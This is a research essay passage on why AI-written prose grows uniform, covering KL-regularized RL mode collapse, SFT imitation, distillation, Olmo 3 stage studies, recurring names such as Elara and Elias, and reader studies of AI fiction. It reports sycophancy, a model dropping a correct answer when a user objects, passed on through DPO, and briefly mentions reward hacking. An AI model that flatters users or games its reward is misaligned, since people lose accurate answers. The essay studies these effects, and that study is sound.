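GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that loss of variety is often the correct solution to the problem that developers set. More data, more computing power or a better algorithm would only bring the model closer to that low-variety solution.

GX-Chen and colleagues compare the probabilities of two answers. If the answers start out equally likely, the ratio between their probabilities after training grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. The paper describes β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

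When two answers earn equal rewards, training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. If a model starts out using one good answer 99 times as often as another, it will still do so after training, whatever the value of β.

When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which answer dominates. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a good answer with a reward of 0.75 had a starting probability of about 1.7%, and a better one with a reward of 1 had about 0.26%. The formula makes them equally likely at β = 0.132. With a larger β, the lower-reward answer is more likely. At β = 0.05, the better answer has 96% of their combined probability. A developer would have to choose β carefully to keep both in regular use, and a value that worked for this pair would not suit most other pairs.

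GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned nothing. Across several values of β, all but one run ended with the model giving a single number, usually 1, which the starting model had favoured. Under the formula, equally rewarded answers should keep their original ratio, so unless that ratio was already extreme, something in training must have narrowed the choice further.

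A test on more ordinary requests showed a much smaller effect. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on real chatbot conversations, using a reward model to score the answers. The average number of distinct answers per prompt fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one standard algorithm and to 3.88 with another, both well within the margin of error. The variety of meaning fell by about an eighth, while the variety of word sequences rose. The trained model may still have been far from the solution that the formula describes. Given this result, we shouldn't assume that the extreme ratios in the theory appear in finished models.

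### The argument that expected reward itself causes collapse

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) attribute the concentration on one answer to the main term of the objective, the average reward. Each answer's reward counts in proportion to how often the model gives that answer, so a common answer gets a larger update than a rare one of the same quality.

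They describe the change in the ratio between two answers, i and j, during idealised training without a penalty:

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

An answer's update signal is p × a, where p is its current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. Suppose a model gives one good answer 50% of the time, another good answer 30% and a useless one 20%. The good answers earn 1 and the useless one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and each good answer has an advantage of 0.2. The more common good answer has an update signal of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the other has 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The more common answer's lead grows although it is no better, and the larger lead favors it further in the next update.

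Sinha and colleagues tested this with a program that moves through a grid to one of two destinations with the same reward. There were 35 paths to destination A and 7 to destination B. If the program had used all 42 paths equally often, it would have reached A 83% of the time. It found both destinations early in training with GRPO, but by the end it went to A almost every time, even though the objective included a bonus for varied behaviour. Similarly, an idea that a language model can express in many ways may crowd out an equally good idea that it can express in only a few.

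The researchers call collapse inevitable, but their own equation limits that claim. If every answer earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the proportions would not change. The common answer gains on equally rewarded ones only while the model still gives worse answers, and it gains more slowly as those disappear. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a KL penalty also opposes this process. With any fixed penalty weight β above zero, the objective has a single best solution, in which equally rewarded answers keep their starting ratio. The argument is therefore strongest for training with no penalty or a very weak one.

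*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes training without the penalty (β = 0) as a common choice when a program can check the answers, as in maths. Developers have been more interested in keeping the penalty for tasks without automatic checks, where reward hacking is a greater risk. Most writing falls into this second group. But the same network is used for both writing and maths, so training it on maths without the penalty might also narrow its prose.

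### Whether the objective or its settings are to blame

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also uses the formula to defend the objective. It proves that, with a KL penalty, the best solution gives some probability to every answer the starting model could produce, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This is true only of total collapse, since no user will ever see an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³, even though that is above zero.

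Dymetman's analysis supports a stronger defence for tasks in which every answer is either right or wrong. Average reward alone gives a model no reason to vary its answers, because repeating one right answer scores the same as using all of them. Adding even a very small penalty does give it a reason. As β approaches zero, the best solution approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed and its right answers in their original proportions. By this reasoning, training with a weak penalty does not reduce the variety of equally good answers.

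But Dymetman also explains why real training may miss this solution. A neural network usually cannot match the ideal probabilities exactly, so training can only approximate them. Dymetman compares two approximations in an example with five possible answers, three of them right. One model is right 93% of the time and keeps the right answers close to their original proportions. The other is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. When β is below about 0.064, the repetitive model scores higher because the penalty is too small to offset its five-point advantage in accuracy.

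A larger β would preserve more variety. Xiao and colleagues show that if two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the tuned model uses each as often as raters prefer it. But a bad answer that loses 95% of comparisons would then still appear 5% of the time. With β = 0.5, the bad answer's share falls to 0.3%, and an opening that wins 55% of comparisons appears only 60% of the time. But an answer that wins 55% of comparisons because its explanation is clearer would also appear only 60% of the time, so most of the benefit of small improvements is lost.

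The disagreement is therefore about whether small differences in reward mostly reflect quality or mostly reflect taste and error. If they reflect quality, developers have good reason to use a small β and accept some sameness in exchange for better answers. Otherwise, a small β turns trivial preferences into fixed habits. The objective doesn't distinguish between these cases. Reward models also rarely give two answers exactly the same score, so the guarantee for equally rewarded answers seldom applies to prose. Two openings that people like equally could differ by 0.2 points for no good reason, which would have the same effect as a real 55% preference.

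Outsiders cannot tell whether this explanation applies to the leading chatbots without knowing the rewards, penalties and stopping points the companies used in training. The explanation also cannot account for narrowing that occurs before preference tuning, which Jang and colleagues found in OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning alone.

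## Fourth explanation: the sameness is learned from training examples

Other models now write many of the example answers that developers use for supervised fine-tuning. If the examples resemble one another, a model that imitates them well will also give answers that resemble one another. According to the fourth explanation, much of the narrowing happens during this fine-tuning. Preference tuning then starts from a model that is already repetitive, and the KL penalty keeps the model close to that starting point.

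Imitation should not exaggerate a slight majority the way preference tuning can. SFT trains a model to make the example answers as probable as possible, which it does best by matching their proportions. If 55% of the example stories open with an anecdote, a model that imitates them perfectly will open 55% of its own stories with one.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested whether imitation copies the variety of its examples. They measured the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

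C(p) = Σ p(y)²

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y. C is 0.5 if two answers are equally likely, and 0.82 if one has a probability of 90% and the other 10%. Skobelev and colleagues proved that the model's C differs from the examples' C by at most √KL(p‖q), where p is the distribution of answers in the examples and q is the model's distribution. A model that matches its examples closely enough must therefore have nearly the same variety.

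They then fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to social surveys. Before this training, three of the models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough examples, the ratio came close to 1 for all four. On programming problems, some models' solutions were at first more varied than people's and others' were less varied, and training moved both groups towards the human level. These results are evidence that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's answers, though they come from surveys and code rather than prose.

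A model can also apply a habit well beyond the examples it was learned from. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to take one side in everyday decisions, such as favouring individual choice over the group. Early in the first pass through the data, models trained with SFT chose that side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which the training had left out. DPO and RLHF also produced one-sided defaults, so the effect is not limited to imitation. The experiment concerned values, but a habit of style might spread in a similar way.

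### Early evidence that blamed RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) provided some of the first careful evidence on which training stage reduces variety. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts by imitating human summaries, then trained it further with RLHF. For each of 500 posts, they collected 16 summaries from the model before RLHF and 16 after.

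After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which suggests that the model had moved towards one general style. The reward model's scoring does not fully explain this second change. When Kirk and colleagues used the reward model only to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries for each post, the picks varied across posts about as much as ordinary SFT summaries did, or more.

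Kirk and colleagues did not include the base model in their diversity tests, so they could not show how much variety SFT had already removed. They also found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF in models that followed general instructions. They suspected that their measures worked badly on long answers. But the training examples also differed, because people had written the example summaries, whereas a single OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, had written the example answers to general instructions. Imitating one model may have removed so much variety that RLHF had little left to remove.

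When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, summaries of the same post became less varied, whereas the third explanation predicts that a stronger penalty preserves more variety. The summaries also got worse, as the researchers had expected.

### The same stages with different examples

Researchers can make a fuller comparison with Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute for AI released its training data and a version of the model from every training stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows several 7-billion-parameter versions that share one base model. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

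Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. In SFT, it learned to imitate about 2.3 million examples from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct answers directly, and its 2.2 million SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

Karouzos and colleagues tested the models on 15 tasks, including maths, code, summaries and stories, and collected 16 answers to each prompt. They removed Think's reasoning and compared only the final answers. Their main measure of diversity was one minus the average similarity between the answers' embedding vectors. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks:

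| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss of variety in both Think and Instruct. DPO reduced variety far more in Instruct than in Think, probably because Instruct had more left to lose. A researcher who looked only at the DPO stage could conclude that preference tuning is almost harmless if they studied Think, or that it is a major cause of sameness if they studied Instruct.

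Instruct's training history makes the case for the role of data stronger than the table suggests. Its SFT started from Think's SFT model, which had only 38% of the base model's diversity, and training on the broader examples raised this to 62%. So SFT reduced diversity with one set of examples and increased it with another. Some of the recovery may come from retraining a narrow model on anything new. A separate run from the base model would have shown whether it did.

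But Instruct lost the diversity it had regained, and after DPO and reinforcement learning it was slightly less diverse than Think. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affect when and how sharply diversity falls, but not how low it ends up. Neither model learned mainly from human-written answers, so the experiment cannot show whether human examples would have left the final model more diverse. DPO might have removed the extra diversity no matter who wrote the examples, as the third explanation predicts.

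The 93% for RL-Zero is weaker evidence against SFT and DPO than it looks, because the RL-Zero models had learned much less about writing. In comparisons judged by GPT-4.1-mini, stories from Think and Instruct beat the base model's 97% of the time, while stories from the RL-Zero models beat them only about half the time. The RL-Zero models kept the base model's variety in stories largely because they still wrote stories like a base model.

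When reinforcement learning did improve open-ended answers, it also made them less varied. On a set of general instructions, the RL-Zero model with the broadest training beat the base model in 77% of comparisons but kept only about half of its diversity. Two more specialised RL-Zero models lost almost as much diversity on the same instructions, with little or no gain in quality. None of these models was trained to imitate example answers after the base stage, so such imitation cannot be the only cause of the narrowing.

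Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the narrowing remained on maths problems, and less than 10% remained on one set of programming problems. They could not do the same for stories, which have no correct answer.

The story results are the most relevant to prose. Think lost 56% of the base model's diversity at SFT, 6% at DPO and 1% in reinforcement learning. Instruct lost 49%, 9% and 4% at the same stages. Most of the loss therefore came before any preference tuning. The broader examples that helped Instruct so much on other tasks reduced the SFT loss by only seven points here.

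### Fewer ideas in more varied words

Karouzos and colleagues also counted how many different words and short word sequences appeared in each set of 16 answers, adjusting for length. The answers generally did not become less varied in wording by this measure. For stories, Think's score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80, while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By another estimate, the base model's 16 stories amounted to about seven distinct ones, and the tuned models' stories to fewer than three.

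The rise in vocabulary may be partly an artefact. Base models sometimes get stuck repeating a sentence, and repetition within one answer lowers the count, so sixteen very different stories could still score low.

These findings explain sameness of content better than they explain tells. A model with a wide vocabulary can still write "this matters" in every article, and comparing answers to one prompt will not reveal a phrase that recurs across thousands of prompts. The study shows that SFT made Olmo's stories alike, but did not identify which training stage produced the phrases it overuses.

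### Preference data that models wrote

Preference tuning can be a kind of imitation, because models often write both answers in a pair. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the 260,000 pairs used to train Olmo 3 Instruct with DPO. In nearly half of them, the preferred answer is simply the one from Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer is from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. In most of the others, GPT-4.1 helped select the preferred answer from a pool of 23 models. Human raters' preference for familiar wording therefore cannot directly explain DPO's effect on Olmo, though a model acting as judge may also favor such wording.

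If one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the choices is:

r(y) = log(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

Here p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the preferred and rejected models assign to the answer y. DPO rewards whatever the preferred model does more often than the rejected one, whether or not it improves the answer.

Blank and colleagues demonstrated this with a form of sycophancy in which a model gives a correct answer, then abandons it when the user objects. Qwen3-32B did this 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Olmo's rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, although the researchers found no examples of the behaviour in the DPO data. When they trained Olmo only on pairs in which the larger Qwen model's answer was preferred to the smaller one's, the rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels, it fell to 0.6%. SFT on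 the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did.

The same process could pass on a model's verbal habits. If Qwen3-32B used a phrase ten times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, DPO would push Olmo towards the phrase even if nobody liked it. Blank and colleagues did not test this, but it would help explain how preference tuning can teach a model telltale phrases that no rater favoured.

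### Elias in the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to trace one well-known habit to particular training data. They gave four models plain requests such as "Write me a story" and collected 20,000 stories. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that reasons before answering.

At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories: three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations (such as keeper, clockmaker and librarian) and one place, the lighthouse. More than half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and 56% of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The 88.3% figure is less surprising because Hamilton and Mimno chose these words for being so common in the stories. But human writers use them far less. "Elias" was about 900 times as common in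 the models' stories as in 2,700 contemporary novels, and only 0.09% of 272,600 stories that people wrote for a Reddit forum mentioned a lighthouse.

Olmo is the only one of the four models with public training data, so Hamilton and Mimno searched that data for the source of the 11 words. The words were rare in the web text used to train the base model, where "Elara" appeared less than once per million words. They were more common in the stories used for post-training, where "Elara" appeared 108 times per million. Even so, only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, or 3.9%, contained any of the 11 words.

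The result partly supports the fourth explanation, because the names are much more common in the post-training stories than in the web text or the novels. But copying the average training story cannot explain how often Olmo used some of the words. A model that reproduced the mix of stories in its post-training data would use the 11 words in about 4% of its own stories. Olmo used "Elara" about 60 times as often as it appears in the post-training stories, and "lighthouse" more than 190 times as often.

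But the 4% may be the wrong comparison. About three-quarters of the post-training stories came from collections of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and many were fan fiction about existing characters. Such stories teach a model little about how to respond when the user specifies nothing. The lighthouse stories were concentrated among the more generic fiction. Hamilton and Mimno do not report what share of the answers to vague requests were lighthouse stories, but if it was large, imitation could explain more of the habit than the 4% suggests.

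Preference tuning could also have multiplied a small starting share. If 3.9% of a model's stories contained one of the words before tuning, and β were 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.52 would raise the share to 88%. In the Bradley-Terry model, stories with that advantage would win only 63% of comparisons. In that case, the model would have learned the lighthouse from the training examples, and preference tuning would have made it far more common.

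The proportions at each stage fit this account but do not prove it. The words appeared in 3.0% of stories in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. But the SFT data were so much larger that they still contained about 70% of all the stories with these words. For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected answers, DPO would not be expected to make the model write about them more often.

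Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo's stories lost most of their variety during SFT, which points to an earlier stage. Hamilton and Mimno tested only the finished Olmo model. If they gave the same requests to the versions released after SFT and after DPO, they could see when Elara and the lighthouse became so common.

Hamilton and Mimno offer a conjecture about why these stories won, which they leave for future research. Many of the other post-training stories contain copyrighted characters or adult material. Training may teach models to avoid both, leaving quiet tales about clockmakers and lighthouse keepers as the safest choice. They also think it likely that all current models learned from the same preference data, but the other three companies' data are not public.

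Even if a shared dataset explains the lighthouses, something specific to each company must have influenced the choice of names. Gemini strongly favoured Elias, GPT favoured Mara and Olmo favoured Elara. Claude rarely used any of the three, yet it mentioned lighthouses more often than the other models did.

### How model text returns to training

Models can learn this sameness most directly through distillation, in which developers train one model on another model's answers, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3 Think. Fictional names help trace this process because they are easy to search for and have little effect on the quality of an answer.

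*The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) studied the names that models give to invented experts. When asked for a single expert, Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez about two-thirds of the time. When asked for two, it paired her with Marcus Chen in 23% of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to use Aris Thorne, often with Lena Petrova, and GPT models often used Elara Voss.

The investigation began with a case of distillation, in which developers had fine-tuned models on text written by Claude. Brzozowski and colleagues compared the models' word probabilities before and after fine-tuning, and recovered the name "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" from models trained on five unrelated subjects. Claude had earlier used this name by default, and the new models had learned it along with the intended material. Phrases could spread in the same way, though they would be harder to trace because people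 use them too.

A company can also train on its own model's writing, as OpenAI did with the goblins. Model-written text even enters the training data of base models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report on the model, the last part of Olmo's base training included reasoning written by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and maths solutions that GPT-4.1 had rewritten for clarity and flow. Comparing a recent base model with its tuned version may therefore understate how much a model has learned from other models.

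Repeated copying can make rare choices disappear. Suppose a model gives 1% of its characters the same unusual name, and developers train its successor on 100 of its stories, each with one character. The name has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of appearing in none of them. The successor then won't learn to use the name from those stories, and neither will models trained on the successor's stories. New human text can reintroduce the name, so the loss should be greatest where developers rely on a few models for their examples.

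Models could also learn the sameness from the web, but this route is slower and less certain. Brzozowski and Chung found the names Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen on hundreds of web pages, including a Spanish-language site about volcanoes that listed them as its expert team. They also found 1,655 records on Zenodo, a public research repository, attributed to nonexistent journals. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, even though the researchers searched by journal, not by her name.

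These pages could end up in training data, but Brzozowski and Chung do not show that any have. Most of the Zenodo records date from March and April 2026, too late to have influenced Olmo 3 or the Claude models that first used the name. "Elara" is also nearly absent from Olmo's web text, which suggests that this model, at least, did not learn the name from the web.

The habit weakened in later models too. Elena Vasquez appeared in about 6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 10% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Brzozowski and Chung believe Anthropic deliberately suppressed the name. They had only 30 answers per model and no information from the company, so a change in the training data could be responsible instead. In either case, the name faded even though copies of it were already on the web.

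### Whether the patterns come from web copywriting

A simpler version of the fourth explanation is that the sameness and filler come from the human text used to train base models. The web is full of advertisements, company blogs and articles written to attract search engines, and much of it is vague, enthusiastic and padded. A paragraph that calls a community garden "more than just a plot of land" could easily have come from a brochure.

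Models probably learned many of these phrases from copywriting, but that does not explain why the phrases became the default. Base models learn from the same web pages, and they match the style of a given human author better than their tuned versions do. Hamilton and Mimno's counts also show that a habit can dominate a model's writing even if it is almost absent from web text.

A more plausible claim is that post-training selects the copywriter's voice from the many that a base model can produce. Example answers for an assistant, like marketing copy, have to be friendly, confident and acceptable to almost anyone. If the examples lean even slightly towards that voice, SFT will teach it, and preference tuning may then strengthen it. Researchers could test this by training two base models, one with marketing copy and one without, and giving both the same post-training. If the tuned models used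 the same stock phrases equally often, the phrases would have to come from the post-training data or from preference tuning amplifying small differences.

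## Do readers dislike this prose?

The explanations lead to different predictions about how people will judge AI prose. If typicality bias is responsible, ordinary readers should share the raters' liking for familiar wording, and preference tuning has succeeded in producing text that people prefer. If reward models exaggerate weak cues, people should reject some of the prose that those models score highly. If training causes sameness by judging each answer separately, people may like each text but still tire of the style. If models are imitating their training examples, readers could like or dislike the result, because models can copy good habits as well as bad ones.

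### Ordinary readers

The best evidence that readers like AI prose comes from people with no special training in writing. In *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. They told some readers that a person had written the story and others that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true. Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). Human and AI stories carried the same mix of labels, so the labels cannot explain the difference. With only six stories, though, one dull human story could have lowered the human average.

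In two further experiments, about 900 people read a story of each kind and guessed where each came from. They did no better than chance. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI tended to guess better, but people who considered themselves knowledgeable about literature did not.

The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a blind test on his blog with eight stories of about 350 words, some by award-winning authors. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers could not reliably identify the AI stories and preferred them to the human ones.

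A much larger test came in March 2026, when The New York Times published a quiz with five pairs of short passages. According to SmarterX, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the AI passages, and the human ones were by the novelists Hilary Mantel, Ursula K. Le Guin and Cormac McCarthy, the poet Elizabeth Bishop and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The latest version of *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports that more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI text. That many readers make the figure precise for those five pairs, but five pairs are a poor sample of human writing. The AI had also chosen the human passages, and according to the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026), some of them were not especially good. The writer Ben Mauk objected that a few sentences cannot show what makes literature work, such as voice and ideas developed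 over thousands of words.

Readers also approve of AI-written text outside fiction. In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, Zhang and Gosline (2023) found that people rated advertising and other persuasive text from GPT-4 above the work of human experts.

A study with many more stories was less favourable to AI. Appel, Malecki and colleagues wrote 100 prompts asking for an entertaining short story, then gave each prompt to one student and to ChatGPT. The 380 readers, who did not know that AI was involved, found the two groups of stories equally entertaining but the AI stories less absorbing.

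None of these tests shows that readers like tells. Someone who chooses an AI story may enjoy its clear plot and put up with its tells. Holloway notes in *News Summary* that much of the speculation about the Villanova result assumes that readers value clarity and simplicity over complexity. When Juzek and Ward varied the overused words directly, raters showed no clear preference for them.

Beating human text is also different from winning in preference tuning, where raters usually compare a model's answers with each other or with another model's. If both answers contain the same stock phrase, choosing between them can't penalize it. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) point out in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* that having raters choose between two bad answers does little to improve a model.

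### Trained readers

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu had eighteen professional writers edit 1,057 paragraphs of literary fiction and creative non-fiction by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers made 8,035 edits and agreed on seven kinds of fault, including clichés and unnecessary exposition. No model's writing was better than the others'. In a later comparison, experts largely preferred the edited paragraphs to the originals. Professionals may agree more easily on such faults than on how to judge a whole text, since Shaib and colleagues' copy-editors could barely agree on which texts were slop.

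The most direct comparison of trained and ordinary readers is Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of literary imitation. They recruited 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing and asked them to imitate 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human excerpts. The writers earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

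GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers: 20 passages by the author they were to imitate, a description of that author's style and an outline of the excerpt's content. The researchers paired each human excerpt with an AI excerpt imitating the same author. Three of the MFA writers and 19 general readers judged each pair without knowing who had written what. They chose the better-written excerpt and, in a separate task, the one closer in style to a passage by the original author, and they had to explain each choice in two or three sentences. The general readers, 516 in all, were college graduates from the United States and Britain.

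For a second comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the author's copy to write the passage from that description. They left the passages that the human writers had imitated out of the training data. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which the researchers compared with the three human excerpts for that author.

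In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI text, one below 1 means they favoured the human text, and 1 means no preference.

| AI text | MFA readers, style | MFA readers, quality | General readers, style | General readers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 0.16 | 0.13 | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| Fine-tuned models | 8.16 | 1.87 | 16.65 | 5.42 |

MFA readers strongly disliked the prompted models' writing, while general readers thought it better written than the human excerpts. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned models' writing to the human excerpts. For the median author, fine-tuning made readers 34 percentage points more likely to choose the AI excerpt for style and 13 points more likely for quality.

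The general readers favoured the ordinary chatbots' prose over the human writers', but they favoured the fine-tuned models' prose by a much wider margin. This suggests that preference tuning has not given the public the style it likes best. The comparison is imperfect, because the test of the fine-tuned models covered fewer authors and fine-tuning changed much more than the models' verbal habits.

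The MFA readers may not have judged on quality alone. They had written the human excerpts that the AI excerpts were compared with, and although they never judged their own, some may have marked down anything that looked like a chatbot's work. Automatic detectors flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, so fine-tuning could have won over the MFA readers either by improving the prose or by making it harder to recognize as AI. For the prompted models, the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between a detector's score and readers' choices, and clichés and two other measured features together accounted for only about 25%. All of the models date from 2024.

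### Effects that work once

One theory is that trained readers object to AI writing because it relies on effects that impress people only until they have seen them too often. In the essay *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, the writer nostalgebraist complained that DeepSeek's R1 crammed its fiction with "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases that catch a reader's attention at once. Scott Alexander discusses the complaint on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. One example, from either R1 or an experimental OpenAI model, is: "I introduced absence and latency like characters who drink tea in empty kitchens." Many such phrases join something abstract to something concrete, and they reuse a few images such as shadows, echoes and rivers.

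In Alexander's account, a model with limited ability and strong pressure to please raters learns easy tricks that take only a list of impressive words and a formula for combining them. A rater with little training in literature who briefly sees a phrase made this way finds it literary, but a reader who has seen such phrases in every third sentence recognises the formula and notices how little they mean. Alexander defines bad taste in much the same way, as the overuse of easy effects that everyone naturally likes but that experienced audiences find irritating.

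The split between MFA and general readers fits this theory, but training in literature is not the same as long exposure to chatbots. Alexander also guesses that the two models learned from human raters with little training who judged their writing. He has doubts about deferring to connoisseurs, who claim to get more pleasure from sophisticated art than other people get from simple art. He points out that they spend much of their time criticising it, and that his small daughter adores a song called "Choo Choo Train". If most readers keep enjoying the eyeball kicks, a developer has little reason to remove them for the sake of a few experts.

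A single rating doesn't measure whether readers will keep enjoying this prose. Suppose a model uses a certain phrase in 30% of its answers. A rater comparing two answers has a 49% chance of not seeing the phrase and only a 9% chance of seeing it in both. A user who reads 20 answers a day will see it about 180 times in a month. The rater's opinion may be accurate for someone seeing the phrase for the first time but may not predict what the user will think of it.

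Repetition can also make people fonder of a style, through the mere-exposure effect, although psychologists have found that liking can fall again after heavy exposure. People who use chatbots every day could therefore grow fond of the style, tire of it, or do one and then the other.

### Knowing that a machine wrote it

Readers' opinions also depend on who they think the author is. In the Villanova experiment, people rated a story higher when they believed a person had written it. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that AI stories presented as human-written received the highest ratings. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes other experiments in which people rated creative writing lower when they learned that AI had produced all or part of it. The researchers tried to reduce this bias, with little success.

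The size of the penalty is less certain. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable difference in readers' ratings of short stories labelled as human, labelled as AI or left unlabelled. The averages on a combined index were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37, respectively. With about 250 readers divided among the three groups, the 0.2-point gap between "human" and "AI" has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest penalty.

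People's stated views of a labelled text may also differ from their behaviour. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a story by GPT-4 and told some of them a human author had written it. According to their summary, reprinted in BahamasB2B's *Who Wrote It Better?*, people said they preferred human work, but most spent as much time and money on the story whichever label it carried.

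The horror novel *Shy Girl* shows how far the two kinds of judgement can differ. According to The Spectator Australia, Hachette bought the self-published book and released it in Britain, where many readers complained that the prose had the hallmarks of AI. A detection program estimated that AI had generated 78% of the text, and the author blamed an editor. Hachette decided to withdraw the book and cancelled the American edition, although Goodreads users had given it a respectable average of 3.5 stars out of five.

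Read argues in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that even in blind tests, readers guess which text is human and then prefer it, because they want to prefer human writing. As evidence, Read cites Porter and Machery's 2024 poetry study, in which people identified the author correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They could see a difference between human and AI poems but drew the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because they mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence. If Read is right, a win for AI in a blind test shows only that readers have mistaken ideas about how AI writes, and their preferences will change as those ideas do.

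The poetry result fits equally well with people liking a poem first and then deciding that a human wrote it. The Villanova experiment is harder for Read to explain, because its readers did not have to guess who wrote each story. Among stories labelled as human-written, those written by AI still scored higher. Some readers may have doubted the label, but the simplest interpretation is that readers preferred the AI text.

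### What is good for one reader and bad for all

A style can please each reader and still make writing as a whole less varied. The standard experiment on this is *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). About 300 people wrote very short stories with access to no AI ideas, one story idea from GPT-4, or up to five. Access to five ideas raised other people's ratings of the stories' novelty by about 8% and of their usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were) by about 9%. The least creative writers gained the most. But stories by people who could use AI ideas were more similar to one another.

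Accepting the help benefited each writer because the judges scored one story at a time. The sameness would be a problem for someone reading the whole collection. The editor who always chose the anecdote had the same problem, but here many people choose independently, so no single editor could notice the result and correct it. The models supplied ideas, not prose, so the experiment is more about sameness of content than about the tells of AI prose.

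Later research suggests that something similar happens outside the laboratory. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review studies in which AI-written college application essays varied less than human ones and disproportionately resembled those of affluent applicants. They also describe a decline in stylistic variety on Reddit and in scientific writing. Trends over time can have other causes, such as a change in who posts on a website. But if the models are responsible, asking readers whether they like individual texts won't reveal the loss of variety, even if many readers answer honestly.

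### Disliking a phrase for the company it keeps

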